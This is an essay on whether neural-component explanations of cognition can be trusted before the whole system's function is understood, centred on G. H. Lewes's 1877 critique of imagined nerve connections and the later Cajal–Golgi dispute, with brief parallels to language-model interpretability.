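# Can explanations of cognition from neural components be trusted before the function of the whole is understood?

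## What is being asked, and the terms needed

An explanation of cognition from neural components describes how nerve cells, or the units of an artificial network, together produce mental abilities such as seeing, remembering and reasoning. Scientists have disagreed for about a century and a half over when to trust such an explanation. Some would withhold trust until someone has described what the whole system does. Others think that an explanation based on careful study of the parts can be trustworthy without that description, and that such study may even reveal what the system is for. The English writer George Henry Lewes raised an early form of the doubt in 1877, when he objected to nerve connections that physiologists had imagined but never seen. Researchers who study the components of language models now disagree over much the same question.

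A person can list and measure every part of a machine without knowing what the machine is for. McGill News (1998) described a talk in Montreal at which the psychologist Steven Pinker held up a device that his mother had found in an antique shop. It had no case, so its works were visible. The rings and the lever suggest that it pushes seeds out of something. Cherries are too small, but olives fit, and the device's blade explains the X on the end of a canned olive, so the device is an olive-pitter.

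The opposite kind of ignorance is even more common. Most people know what a refrigerator is for, but as Friedman (1974) pointed out in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, few understand why it behaves as it does. Pinker (1997) concluded in *Organs Of Computation* that learning what a contraption is for gives insight into why its parts are arranged as they are. That seems right, but in his own demonstration the parts also gave clues to the purpose, since the rings and the lever suggested seeds before anyone picked up an olive. The olive-pitter is also an easy case, because it has a designer, a handful of parts and one job.

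### Function, mechanism, component

A functional characterisation describes what a system does, under what range of conditions and for what purpose, without specifying which parts do it. For the olive-pitter, it might be that when someone squeezes the levers, the device removes the stone from a fruit the size of an olive, so that people can eat the fruit without biting on the stone. A similar idea in philosophy of science is the phenomenal model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a definition by the philosophers Craver and Kaplan, in which such a model describes a mechanism's inputs, its outputs and whatever modulates them, but omits the relevant internal causes. A functional characterisation must also include the purpose. A table of every squeeze and the resulting blade movement would be a phenomenal model of the olive-pitter, even if it didn't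 mention olives or why anyone would want them pitted.

A mechanistic explanation describes how a system's parts, their activities and their arrangement produce what the system does. The arrangement matters as much as the parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a pile of sand, whose mass is the sum of the masses of its grains, with a mantle clock, which would no longer be a clock if its parts were swapped around.

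A component is a part cited in a mechanistic explanation, such as a neuron, a synapse, a transistor or a unit of an artificial network. Many parts are not components. The shine on the olive-pitter, for example, does nothing to remove the stone. Which parts count as components depends on what one wants to explain. The Stanford entry states this as a principle: "All mechanisms are mechanisms of some phenomenon."

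### Neurons and artificial networks

A neuron is a nerve cell. It receives signals from other cells, mostly on branching extensions called dendrites, and these signals raise or lower the voltage across its outer membrane. If the voltage passes a threshold, a typical neuron fires, sending an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second along its output fibre, the axon. A synapse is the junction where one neuron affects another. At most synapses in the human brain, the arriving pulse releases a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength can change with experience. Most neuroscientists think these changes are a large part of how animals learn. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, each of which may have thousands of synapses.

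An artificial neural network is a computer calculation loosely modelled on this picture. Its units pass numbers instead of pulses. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight (the strength of that particular connection), adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum. A common rule replaces every negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Take a unit with two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −3, and a constant of 1. If the inputs are 2 and 0, the sum is 2 and so is the activation. If they are 2 and 1, the sum is −1 and the activation is zero, so the second input works as a veto. During training, a program adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network's outputs improve. The weights then stay fixed, while the activations change with every new input. Since nobody chooses the weights by hand, the people who built a network can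 read every weight and activation exactly and still not know what a given unit contributes. Brain researchers have rarely had anything like that access to the brain's parts, which makes artificial networks good for testing how far access alone can take an explanation.

### When the evidence fits more than one mechanism

According to the Stanford entry, one norm of good mechanistic explanation is that it should capture how a mechanism actually works, not merely how it might have worked. This norm is hard to meet when the evidence fits several incompatible explanations, a problem called underdetermination.

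*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) discusses how animals locate sounds. A barn owl in the dark can tell how far to the left or right a sound comes from. A sound on the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right, and in 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way to turn that difference into a direction. Signals from the two ears travel along paths of varying length to a row of cells, each of which responds only when both signals arrive together. If the left signal starts first, the two arrive together at a cell that has a longer path from the left ear. Which cell responds therefore indicates where the sound came from. Experiments on barn owls later confirmed much of this scheme, but gerbils solve the same problem with a different procedure and a different circuit. Even exact measurements of an animal's ability to locate sounds would therefore not show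 which of the two circuits it uses.

The difficulty also arises for researchers who start from the circuit. Krakauer and colleagues note that the same circuit may generate different behaviours, in which case even a perfect diagram of it would not show what the animal is using it for.

In artificial networks, it is not settled what should count as a part. Single units often do not match any role a person can recognise, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations, look for better parts. A popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns to describe a network's activations as combinations of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe that these features are not the only possible way to divide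 up the activity, and call them underdetermined as mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) grant that the number and fineness of the features vary with the experimenter's choices, but see this as less of a problem because they doubt that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists describe a neuron firing and also describe the channels in its membrane opening and closing, and the two descriptions are compatible. This is a fair point about descriptions at different levels of detail, but it does not cover two sets of features that imply different results for the same intervention, so researchers have to check whether the sets conflict in this way.

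### What it means to trust an explanation

A person who trusts an explanation may believe that it is true, think that the evidence justifies it, or be willing to rely on it when predicting what the system will do or intervening to change it. People often hold these attitudes together, so they are easy to confuse.

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, required the statements that do the explaining to be true, not just strongly confirmed by the available evidence. They had a good reason to separate truth from justification in this way. If strong confirmation were enough, an account could be a correct explanation for some years and then stop being one when new evidence counted against it. It is more sensible to say that the account was never correct, though people once had good grounds for believing it.

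Reliance is possible without either. A sailor can predict a storm from a falling barometer without knowing why the storm is coming. Parkinson's disease is an example closer to the subject. Loss of the chemical dopamine slows patients' movement, and drugs that raise dopamine partly and temporarily reverse this, so doctors can rely on the connection. Krakauer and colleagues deny that the connection explains why a shortage of dopamine should make people slow. For that they turn to experiments on how patients move, which suggested that patients had lost an implicit motivation to move fast because the way they weighed effort against accuracy was skewed.

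Successful intervention can also suggest the wrong role for a component. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted song at once because it upset circuits further along, while permanently destroying the region (a lesion) caused only a temporary deficit. An experimenter who had used only sudden silencing could have predicted its effect on the next bird, but might have credited the region with a function it does not have.

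The dispute over function and parts is mainly about justification. Critics say that people who explain cognition from neural components before the function of the whole is understood lack sufficient grounds for their explanation. Nobody argues that the explanation must be false because it came first.

### What "before" can mean

The demand to understand function before mechanism is also ambiguous, and *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* contains all its meanings. The simplest is about the order of research. Krakauer and colleagues recommend that, in most cases, researchers analyse a behaviour before studying how neurons carry it out. One could reject this advice about planning, on the grounds that the best order is a matter of convenience or luck, without challenging any deeper claim.

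A stronger claim is that an explanation needs a description of function as evidence. Mirror neurons, first found in monkeys, fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Some researchers inferred that the watching monkey understands the other's intention. Krakauer and colleagues object that this inference needed an independent behavioural experiment showing that the monkey understood anything, and that nobody had done one. If a later experiment showed this, the objection would no longer apply, so the stronger claim requires the evidence but does not require it to come first.

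Another claim is that a mechanistic explanation makes no sense without a description of what the mechanism does. Krakauer and colleagues say that this dependence is part of the very concept of a mechanism. The Stanford principle about phenomena supports them, but less than it may seem to, because a phenomenon can be as simple as a muscle twitching or a number going up on a screen. According to the same entry, the broadly accepted minimal definition of a mechanism deliberately omits the requirement that its product be a function, so that it includes mechanisms that serve no end. An explanation from parts must therefore explain some phenomenon, but it does not follow that anyone needs to know what the whole system is for, or how it behaves across its full range of conditions. The history of particular explanations can test only the evidential claim.

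### The three views

The function-first view holds that a mechanistic explanation can be trusted only once someone has characterised the function of the whole. It would count heavily against this view if, in even one clear case, researchers built an explanation from the parts without any such characterisation, and the explanation then passed tests it could easily have failed.

The components-first view holds that careful study of the parts can by itself justify trusting an explanation, and may reveal what the function is. Because this is a claim about what can happen, a single failure is only weak evidence against it. Stronger evidence would be a series of cases in which investigators had excellent records of the parts but no guidance about function, and ended up with rival explanations they could not choose between or with a wrong explanation they were confident in.

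On the joint view, researchers should develop descriptions of function and of mechanism together, using each to correct the other. This view would be weakened if the best explanations turned out to involve correction in only one direction, or if developing the two descriptions in a fixed order worked just as well. It is the hardest of the three views to refute, because almost any research history includes some movement between function and mechanism. Its defenders should therefore be able to point to actual revisions of both descriptions.

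Authors do not always hold just one of these positions. Krakauer and colleagues are the best-known recent advocates of putting function first, and in *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Rutt discusses with Krakauer the thesis that the analysis of behaviour is "epistemically prior", meaning that it comes first in the order of knowing. But in their article, Krakauer and colleagues also expect behavioural and neural work to inform each other in a loop once the behavioural work has begun. Their best evidence is the barn owl, where Jeffress's proposal guided the anatomists. They find it hard to imagine that recording and staining alone would have led to the same account. They may be right, but the owl shows that this order worked once, and their difficulty imagining an alternative is weak evidence about what other methods could have achieved.

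The same article presents the components-first view mostly as its critics see it, as a tacit faith that ever better tools for recording and manipulating neurons will lead to understanding. Interpretability research has a more modest counterpart in bottom-up methods, which begin from the data. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts these with top-down methods, which begin by listing algorithms that a network might be running. Even researchers who work bottom-up, though, have usually already chosen a behaviour to explain.

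Williams and colleagues come close to the joint view, as do Hu and colleagues. Williams and colleagues say that the search for a mechanism typically begins by characterising a phenomenon, and that behaviour continues to constrain the hypotheses after that, for instance when odd failures in edge cases fit one algorithm but not another. Hu and colleagues want researchers to specify precisely what they are explaining, and to treat their choice of component as a hypothesis to revisit as results come in.

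### Explaining the obscure by the more obscure

Much of the suspicion of neural explanations comes from an old rule against *obscurum per obscurius*, explaining something obscure by something more obscure. For example, someone who asks why a dog barks at the postman learns little from being told that the barking centre in its brain fired, if nobody has ever found such a centre.

The rule would forbid most of science if it banned explanations that appeal to unfamiliar things. The physicist P. W. Bridgman did think that explaining a situation means reducing it to elements so familiar that we stop being curious about them. Friedman replies that physics regularly explains the familiar by the unfamiliar, as when it explains the reflection of light by electromagnetic waves and the boiling of water by the motion of molecules. He adds that we need not even understand the thing that does the explaining.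 The behaviour of fundamental particles may be a brute fact and still explain other facts just as well. So the unfamiliarity of neurons, or of activations in a network with billions of weights, is no objection to explanations that appeal to them.

The part of the rule that survives is about evidence. Atoms are strange, but by the early twentieth century physicists could estimate the number of molecules in a given quantity of matter from the jiggling of particles in water, from radioactivity and from the blue of the sky, and the estimates agreed. A barking centre inferred only from barking has no such support. Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that an explanation be testable does not exclude it because, as they acknowledge, any set of statements that entails an observable event already has that event as a testable consequence. A stricter and more useful requirement is that an explanation's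 components should have some support beyond their ability to explain what they were invented to explain before anyone trusts the explanation. People may still guess, as they first did about atoms, but they should not treat a connection between two nerve cells as a finding when the only reason to draw it is that a theory requires it.

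## George Henry Lewes's objection to imagined nerve connections, 1877

George Henry Lewes (1817–1878) was a journalist, critic and biographer of Goethe who took up physiology in middle life. Rylance (2004), in *Convex and Concave*, places him among the freelance intellectuals who developed psychology in Victorian Britain outside established institutions. Lewes did his own microscope work on tadpoles, crayfish, molluscs and the embryos of ducks and moles. *The Physical Basis of Mind* was the third of five volumes of his *Problems of Life and Mind*, according to Brewminate's *On G. H. Lewes's Problems of Mind, 1874–1879*. After he died, his partner, the novelist George Eliot, revised the unfinished part for publication in 1879.

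In *The Physical Basis of Mind* (1877), George Henry Lewes complained that students of the nervous system mistook a great deal of hypothesis for observation. He compared the observation to the bread and the hypothesis to the wine on Falstaff's tavern bill in Shakespeare, which charges for a halfpenny's worth of bread and two gallons of wine. He admitted that he had believed much of the accepted account himself for many years.

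### The route in the textbooks

The spinal cord has a core of grey matter. In cross-section, two arms of it point towards the back (the posterior horns) and two towards the front (the anterior horns). Sensory nerves enter the cord at the back and motor nerves leave it at the front. Lewes accepted that much as certain. The textbooks of his time went further and described a route from cell to cell:

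1. A stimulus at the surface of the body, such as a pinprick, excites a sensory fibre.
2. The fibre carries the excitation to a cell in the posterior horn.
3. A connecting fibre carries it on to a motor cell in the anterior horn.
4. Another fibre carries it from the motor cell to a muscle, which contracts.

Physiologists called this a nervous arc and used it to explain reflexes. To explain the mind, they added higher arcs, in which the sensory cell also sent a fibre up to the brain. There the excitation passed through more cells before an impulse came back down to the motor cells, and the resulting movement counted as voluntary. Along the way, the impression became a sensation in one cell, an idea in another and a volition in a third. The cells generated the "nerve-force", and the fibres only conducted it.

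An experimenter could tell what the lower arc was supposed to achieve by pricking the skin and watching the muscle. But the textbooks named the higher arcs without explaining what a cell would have to do to turn a sensation into an idea, so nobody could have checked whether a given cell was doing it.

Lewes examined each link in the nerve route, comparing what textbooks showed, which he called imaginary anatomy, with what anatomists had seen, which he called objective anatomy.

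| Link | Imaginary anatomy | Objective anatomy in 1877 |
|---|---|---|
| Skin to posterior horn | The sensory fibre ends in a cell | The fibre enters the grey matter, but nobody had seen it enter a cell |
| Posterior horn to anterior horn | A fibre joins the sensory cell to the motor cell | Nobody had found such a fibre |
| Anterior horn to muscle | The motor cell's fibre runs out to the muscle | In a few cases, an extension of a cell reached the root of a motor nerve |
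| Spinal cord to brain and back | Unbroken fibres run up and down | Fibres enter the grey matter and disappear among granules, fibrils and cells |

Only the link from cell to muscle had any direct support, and that support was weak. Three leading anatomists had "once or twice" followed an unbranched extension of a cell as far as the root of a motor nerve, and inferred that it became a nerve fibre there. But another anatomist, Jakob Henle, had seen a branched extension enter a root too, and nobody thought that nerve fibres began as branched extensions. Entering a root therefore did little to show that an extension became a fibre. Lewes's objection was that no one had ever demonstrated the textbook route, not that it was false.

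### Drawing what the theory required

Anatomists drew the missing links because they thought physiology required them. Lewes gave several examples of these requirements, which amount to predictions. One was that every nerve cell must have at least two fibres, one to carry excitation in and one to carry it out. The idea came from cells of this kind in fishes, and others generalised it without checking elsewhere. When an eminent friend insisted that a cell without both fibres was impossible, Lewes invited the friend to his workroom to see a thousand of them.

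Another requirement was that each fibre run singly from end to end, so anatomists described fibres as unbranched, though they do branch. Cells also had to be most plentiful where nervous activity was most energetic. Lewes countered this with Ludwig Stieda's counts from the eel's spinal cord, which found no cells in some parts, two or three in others, and never more than ten. Yet each segment of the cord produces vigorous reflexes.

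In Lewes's account, several predictions of the scheme had already failed, and its supporters were explaining the failures away. For instance, when some cells turned out to have only one fibre, some supporters supposed that it soon split into an incoming and an outgoing branch. Lewes thought they were bending the observation to fit the hypothesis. But he also reported that in 1875 Louis Ranvier had described cells whose single fibre joined a sensory fibre to make a T. This resembles the split fibre Lewes had objected to, which suggests that an adjustment made to save a theory can be correct, even though it deserves suspicion.

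Lewes also thought that experiments on the spinal cord ruled out the textbook arrangement. An experimenter could cut through the back half of the cord at one level and the front half at another, and excitation would still pass in both directions if a bridge of grey matter remained. This result counts against an explanation that relies entirely on long, unbroken fibres. But Lewes went too far when he called the arrangement "absolutely irreconcilable" with experiment, because the result is compatible with a chain of short connections through the remaining grey matter.

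### What preparation removes

Even honest anatomists had to alter nerve tissue to study it, because living tissue is no firmer than cream and an untreated piece shows almost nothing under a microscope. They tore it apart, removed fat and fluid, and hardened the rest with alcohol or acids, which took out water and changed its shape. They did not know how the parts had been arranged beforehand.

Lewes was surprised to find no trace of cells in the fresh spinal cord of a duck embryo. That same morning he had seen cells in the cord of a younger chick, after soaking it in a weak chemical solution. He believed that both cords contained cells and that the chemical had made them visible in the chick. In other cases, he thought, an observer could rarely tell whether a chemical had revealed a structure or produced it.

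Lewes put more trust in freezing, because experimenters had repeatedly frozen the brains of living animals and the brains had recovered when they thawed. But thin slices of frozen tissue were still hard to read without a stain, and stains did not always colour the same part.

Lewes thought that before anatomists relied on treated tissue, they should show that the forms they saw had existed before the treatment and estimate what the removed material had contributed. He asked readers to imagine someone who removes the coal and steam from a steam-engine to make it easier to examine, then takes it apart and explains the engine from its pieces. He added that once we know what coal and steam do, we can leave them out of the description.

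The person in the example may know that the engine pulls trains, but lacks some of its parts and doesn't know what those parts did. A fuller inventory of the parts would do much to fix this, so the example is not an early version of the function-first view.

Lewes's strongest support came from Albert Kölliker, a leading anatomist of the period. In the 1867 edition of his handbook on tissues, Kölliker wrote that he had once been confident that he could base a hypothetical account of the spinal cord's arrangement on fact. The further he looked into the cord's fine structure, "the less my confidence became", and he now thought it was too early for such an account. His doubt is especially credible because he had every reason to want the project to succeed. His experience also supports studying components, because he lost confidence by examining the parts more closely, not by learning something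 new about what the cord does.

### A finger-post but not a foundation

Lewes's argument from the missing observations is the simplest of his arguments and the best supported:

Lewes's first premise is that nobody has observed the connections that supposedly carry an impression from cell to cell and turn it into a sensation, an idea and a volition.

Premise 2: An unverified hypothesis may guide research, but it cannot support a conclusion that has no other support.

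Premise 3: Doctors and psychologists base theories of disease and of mental processes on these connections.

Conclusion: Until someone verifies the connections, anatomy gives those theories no support.

The first premise is true of most of the route, as the table shows, but Lewes acknowledged one partial exception. He doubted that neighbouring cells normally join directly, and Kölliker had thought that apparent junctions were illusions. In 1875, however, the anatomist Willigk reported junctions that even Kölliker accepted. Lewes added this finding and its figures in a note, but seven junctions among hundreds of cells in 64 preparations were hardly enough to support a theory of the whole nervous system.

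On the third premise, Lewes said that some writers restated known facts in terms of imaginary anatomy and presented the result as a discovery. Suppose someone sees a dog and remembers being bitten. A psychologist of this kind would say that a sensory cell has passed its excitation to an idea cell. As with the barking centre, the only evidence for this transfer is the thing it is supposed to explain.

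The second premise needs more care, because Lewes did not want to ban guessing. A hypothesis, he wrote, may serve "as a finger-post, not as a foundation". He compared it to a torchbearer who looks for a lost child in one direction. Only finding the child shows that the torchbearer took the right path. But Lewes often wrote as if no one could believe in a connection until someone had seen it. That standard is too strict, and it would have kept atoms out of physics long after there was good evidence for them. His final statement of the rule is better because it forbids only deductions "not otherwise verified", which leaves room for indirect evidence.

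Lewes relied on indirect evidence himself. Nobody could watch an excitation cross the grey matter, but he was certain that the grey matter was continuous in some way, because excitations did cross it. Physiologists had also inferred how the cord is built from what it does, but they inferred more than he did. If an excitation gets across, there must be some path, but the path need not be a fibre from one particular cell to another. Lewes pointed out that a servant can hear a bell without a wire from the bell to her ear.

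Lewes did not always follow his own rule. Between the cells and fibres lies a granular material that anatomists called neuroglia, or nerve-cement. In hardened tissue it contained a fine network, and Lewes warned that nobody could tell whether the network existed in the living brain. Yet later in the book he asked readers to accept "the anatomical fact of a vast network" continuous with the cells and fibres, and he built his own theory of nervous action on it. The later discovery that neurons are separate cells that meet at synapses ruled out such a network.

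### The superstition of the nerve-cell

Lewes could remember when nerve cells had a minor place in physiology. Two anatomists drew attention to them in the 1830s, but for some time no one knew what they did. Then physiologists came to believe that the cells were tiny batteries, and after that, Lewes complained, there was no limit to what people would attribute to them. One Dutch author, Schröder van der Kolk, described hunger-cells and thirst-cells. In a recent treatise, an author Lewes declined to name wrote that cells are smaller the more mental their work is, and that medium-sized cells make an impulse less spiritual on its way to the muscles.

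A more respectable classification also used size, with large cells classed as motor and small ones as sensory. Lewes replied that large cells occur in sensory regions and small ones in motor regions, and that most of the motor region of a tortoise's spinal cord has no large cells.

He called this "the superstition of the nerve-cell", and he traced it to a general fault in how people use analysis. The argument does not depend on whether anyone has seen the connections:

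Premise 1: To study one element of a living system, an investigator has to set the others aside.

Premise 2: The system does what it does through all these elements working together.

Premise 3: Physiologists have credited the cell with the work of the whole without putting back what they set aside.

Conclusion: Their studies of the cell do not show that it is the cell that senses, thinks or wills.

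The first premise is hardly controversial, and the examples above support the third. The second is harder to assess, because elements can work together and still contribute very unequally. Lewes argued that cells could not be the controlling element, because they make up less than a hundredth of nerve tissue. But size is a poor guide to importance, as the small blade of Pinker's olive-pitter shows.

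He also argued that cell and fibre must have the same properties because they consist of the same substance, just as lead keeps its properties when drawn into a wire. This argument is even weaker, because parts made of the same brass do different jobs in a clock depending on their shape and position. His better evidence was that a nerve fibre can still conduct after being cut off from its cell. This shows that the cell is not the only active element, but not that it is unimportant.

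In the posthumous volume of *Problems of Life and Mind*, Lewes extended the argument from the cell to the brain. He granted that processes in the brain might be the mainspring of intelligence and emotion, but said that calling intelligence the special property of brain tissue was like calling time-telling the special property of a watch-spring. This is a good warning for anyone who interprets lesions, because removing the spring stops the hands but doesn't show that the spring tells the time.

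The warning does not show that every part of the brain contributes equally to everything, though Lewes sometimes wrote as if it nearly did. Rylance notes that the 1870s brought major discoveries about which brain regions serve sight and language. Lewes could accept them, since he agreed that the eye has a special role in seeing. He also claimed that animals without cerebral hemispheres still have sensations, but the experiments showed only that such animals still respond to stimuli. His opponents disputed whether those responses involve sensation.

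Whole nerve centres could be imaginary too. Physiologists had noticed that one stimulus can cancel the effect of another. A headless frog moves its leg when an experimenter irritates it, but not if the experimenter pinches its back harder at the same moment. To explain such cases, some physiologists proposed centres of inhibition, and then further centres to inhibit those. One of them, Thomas Lauder Brunton, compared this scheme to the way ancient astronomers kept adding circles upon circles to save their model of the planets, though he thought the scheme useful until something better came along.

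Lewes thought a better explanation was that any nerve centre can stop the action of another when their excitations conflict. He allowed that looking for inhibitory centres might lead someone to a real path, such as the nerve that slows the heart. But his own explanation was not much of an advance. He said that excitation discharges where tension is highest and resistance lowest, but he could measure either in a nerve centre only by seeing where the discharge went.

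### Why a correct wiring diagram would not be enough

Lewes thought that even if the textbooks had been right about every fibre, they would still have failed to explain how the nervous system behaves. They could not explain why the pain of a pinprick stays in the finger if everything connects to everything else, or why some stimuli set off movements all over the body if excitation stays within each fibre. A few grains of snuff cause a violent sneeze, though pinching or even cutting the nerves of the nose need not cause one. People also learn and unlearn actions, which would be strange if excitation always ran along the same track. Lewes concluded that the elements of the nervous system keep combining in new ways. In a later passage that Rylance quotes, he compared them to the pieces of glass in a kaleidoscope.

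One reply to Lewes is that fixed connections can differ in strength, and that their strength can change. Lewes considered a version of this reply, in which some fibres resist excitation more than others, and dismissed it as a restatement of the facts. He was right that "greater resistance" explains nothing if the only sign of resistance is that the excitation went elsewhere. But if someone can measure the resistance separately, it can explain why the excitation took the path it did, and a list of connections would not include it. Lewes's objection therefore applies only to a wiring diagram that lacks measurements of what each connection does.

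### The brain and the survey of mental processes

Neither the missing fibres nor the overrated cell gives any reason to describe the mind before its mechanism. Both are faults that more careful work on the parts could correct. The passage that comes closest to the function-first view is a short one at the end of the preface. Lewes had meant to include an account of what the brain does in physiological and psychological processes. He postponed it until a survey of psychological processes could accompany it and make it "more intelligible". Spelled out, his reasoning is roughly this:

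Premise 1: An account of the brain's part in mental processes is easier to understand alongside a survey of those processes.

Premise 2: The 1877 volume contains no such survey.

Conclusion: The account of the brain should wait until the survey can go with it.

This remark is about how to arrange a book, and it is considerably weaker than the function-first view. Lewes wanted the survey to accompany the account of the brain, not necessarily to precede it. He wanted it to aid understanding, and did not say there whether a reader should believe an account that lacked one.

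A related argument is stronger, though Lewes did not state it in the preface. The textbooks had no evidence for their claim that a certain cell turns a sensation into an idea. They also could not have confirmed it by observing the cell, because nobody had said how having an idea differs from having a sensation.

Elsewhere Lewes treated anatomy and psychology as depending on each other, which puts him nearer to the joint view. He gave the anatomist the tasks of finding the function of a known organ and the organ of a known function. He denied that psychologists who had not studied the organism had any right to be heard on how mental states arise. He also expected anatomy to correct psychology, for instance where introspection suggests a sharp division between sensation and movement that is not found in the tissues.

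In the posthumous volume, Lewes attempted what the preface had promised. Its chapter on where mental processes take place in the body opens by referring back to a survey of feeling, thinking and willing, which fits the order of the chapters, though the prefatory note admits that this order is partly conjecture. In that chapter Lewes used descriptions of mental processes to correct a claim about mechanism. The psychologist Alexander Bain held that remembering a sensation involves exactly the same parts of the nervous system as having it. Lewes replied that his idea of a bell might bring back its sound but not the hardness and coldness of the metal, so the two processes could not follow quite the same path. He also knew of a man who had lost the sight of both eyes in youth and could still fish in rivers he remembered, picturing each bend and bush without working eyes.

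These results are modest, but each rules something out, which the hunger-cells never did. The results did not settle the main question. Lewes preferred the hypothesis that sensations and ideas are different states of one centre, but he admitted that there was also much to be said for giving ideas their own seat, closely connected with the seat of sensation. The survey had helped him state the two hypotheses clearly, but not choose between them with any confidence. He thought it hopeless to map the mind's organs until someone had traced each kind of sensation and thought to its bodily conditions.

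### The same complaint in defence of an independent mind

In 1879 a physician named J. H. Winn made a complaint much like Lewes's, but for a different purpose. An anonymous article in the *Edinburgh Review* had told the public that the brain turns impressions into ideas and that every mental action uses up some of the brain's substance. In *Mind and Living Particles*, Winn objected that neurologists were generalising hastily from a few facts about nerve cells. He argued that no one had shown that the brain's structure changes with each act of the intellect. Anatomists could not examine the living brain under a microscope because of the skull, he said, and the dead cells they did examine were as different from living ones as a corpse is from a living body.

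Winn also accused the anonymous writer of begging the question. Old people forget things, and their nerves may decay, but it does not follow that they forget because their nerves have decayed.

Lewes could have agreed with most of this, but he objected to bad evidence whether or not religion was at stake. Winn was defending the belief that the mind is an entity in its own right, which acts through the brain without depending on it. He feared that the new physiology would destroy moral responsibility and religion, and he said that the neurologists' hasty conclusions would have mattered comparatively little if the question had belonged only to physical science.

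Lewes did not believe in a separate mind either. He compared mental and neural events to the convex and concave surfaces of the same sphere. He wrote that the living organism thinks, just as the mechanism of a clock, and not some principle inside it, tells the time. Winn's independent mind is the kind of principle Lewes rejected.

Winn's one positive argument was that the material of the brain is always being renewed, so memories stored as marks on brain cells should vanish as new matter replaces the old. This doesn't follow, because a pattern can outlast the material that carries it. A scar, for example, lasts for decades even though the body keeps replacing its substance. The rest of Winn's case relies on gaps in the physiologists' evidence, which are not evidence that a mind can do without a brain. He asked the physiologists to demonstrate their mechanism but did not demonstrate his own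 alternative.

People on Winn's side of the argument did not regard Lewes as an ally. A hostile 1879 review of his *Problems of Life and Mind*, printed under the same title, called him a dilettante and said his leaning towards materialism was perfectly obvious. But he was more cautious than either camp about what nerve cells do. Microscope observations then suggested that the cells are often isolated from one another and from the fibres. If so, Lewes said, he did not know what part they play in nervous action and did not have even a hypothesis.

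## What later research made of the imagined connections, 1887-1955

Lewes had no hypothesis about nerve cells partly because the stains of his day did not show where a cell's branches went. The Italian physician Camillo Golgi had developed a better stain in 1873, but few anatomists knew of it when Santiago Ramón y Cajal took it up in Spain in 1887. According to The Scientist's *The Neuron Doctrine, circa 1894*, Golgi soaked blocks of preserved tissue in silver nitrate, which gave anatomists their most detailed view yet of whole nerve cells, from the tips of the dendrites to the ends of the axons. The stain blackens only a few cells, apparently at random, and leaves the rest clear, so an anatomist can follow one cell's branches through what would otherwise be a solid tangle.

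### The arc that existed

In his Nobel lecture, *The structure and connexions of neurons* (1906), Ramón y Cajal reported that an axon ends in fine branches that press against the bodies and dendrites of other cells without merging with them. In the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, some endings form a basket around a cell's body and others climb along its dendrites. He argued that such elaborate contacts would make no sense if the fibres merged.

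In the spinal cord, he and others traced much of the route that Lewes had called imaginary:

| Link | Textbooks of Lewes's time | What anatomists had found by 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| Skin to spinal cord | The sensory fibre ends in a cell in the posterior horn | The fibre belongs to a cell outside the cord; inside the cord it forks, and its twigs end around many cells |
| Sensory side to motor side | A fibre joins the sensory cell to the motor cell | Some side branches of the sensory fibre run straight to motor cells; others reach cells that pass the excitation on |
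| Motor cell to muscle | The motor cell's fibre runs out to the muscle | As the textbooks said |
| Spinal cord up to the brain | Unbroken fibres | A relay of several cells, with one junction in the thalamus, deep in the brain |

The arc existed, although the textbooks had drawn it wrongly. Ramón y Cajal gave much of the credit for the link between sensory fibres and motor cells to Albert Kölliker, who by 1867 had lost confidence in diagrams of the cord. Kölliker had at first supported Golgi's very different account of the nervous system (Hektoen International, 2023), but later changed sides.

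Golgi (1906), in *The neuron doctrine*, described a diffuse network that every nerve cell contributes to and that links all parts of the nervous system. He had followed sensory fibres as they divided into finer and finer threads, until he lost them in this network, and he insisted that the network was an anatomical fact, not a hypothesis. Bock (2013), in *Cajal, Golgi, Nansen, Schäfer and the Neuron Doctrine*, describes Golgi's theory as one of fused cells, but Golgi thought that excitation could also pass between threads that merely lay close together. He still could not accept that each cell is an independent unit.

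Ramón y Cajal and Golgi even disagreed about the baskets of fibres around the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum. Ramón y Cajal saw the fibres end there, while Golgi was sure that they only passed by on their way into the network. Lewes had asked for observation in place of imagination, but both men had observed the parts with the same stain and still disagreed.

Ramón y Cajal had the better evidence, partly because several other stains also showed him free endings and none showed him an equally clear junction. Experiments on cut nerves also supported him. Some of his opponents, who believed that a nerve fibre forms from a chain of many cells, had cut nerves and placed obstacles between the two ends. Months later, they found that the far end had often regenerated without any visible connection to the near end, which suggested that it had rebuilt its own fibres. But when Ramón y Cajal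 and the Romanian neurologist Gheorghe Marinesco used a stain that picks out young fibres, they found many of them crossing the scar by roundabout routes. Golgi accepted that new fibres grow from old ones, but replied that this does not show that each fibre comes from a single cell. *Golgi and Cajal Continuity Vs Contact* (2022) notes that final proof of Ramón y Cajal's view came many years later, from the electron microscope.

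Ramón y Cajal also helped work out that excitation normally runs from a neuron's dendrites to its axon. He could not see the direction in a dead, stained cell, so he inferred it from places such as the retina, where light acts on the cells at one end and the optic nerve leaves from the other. This inference required a little knowledge of function as well as anatomy, though it is often treated as a triumph of pure anatomy.

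### What happens at the gap

The English physiologist Charles Sherrington named the contact between neurons the synapse in 1897. He could not see what happened there, so he inferred it from reflexes. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner outlined the method in a book that was otherwise critical of such inferences. As Skinner explained in *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), the physiologist begins with the whole reflex and subtracts whatever the sense organ, the nerve trunk and the muscle can account for. The remaining peculiarities presumably belong to the synapse. For example:

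- Excitation takes extra time to get across.
- The outgoing discharge often lasts longer than the incoming one.
- A single weak discharge may have no effect, although several in quick succession do.
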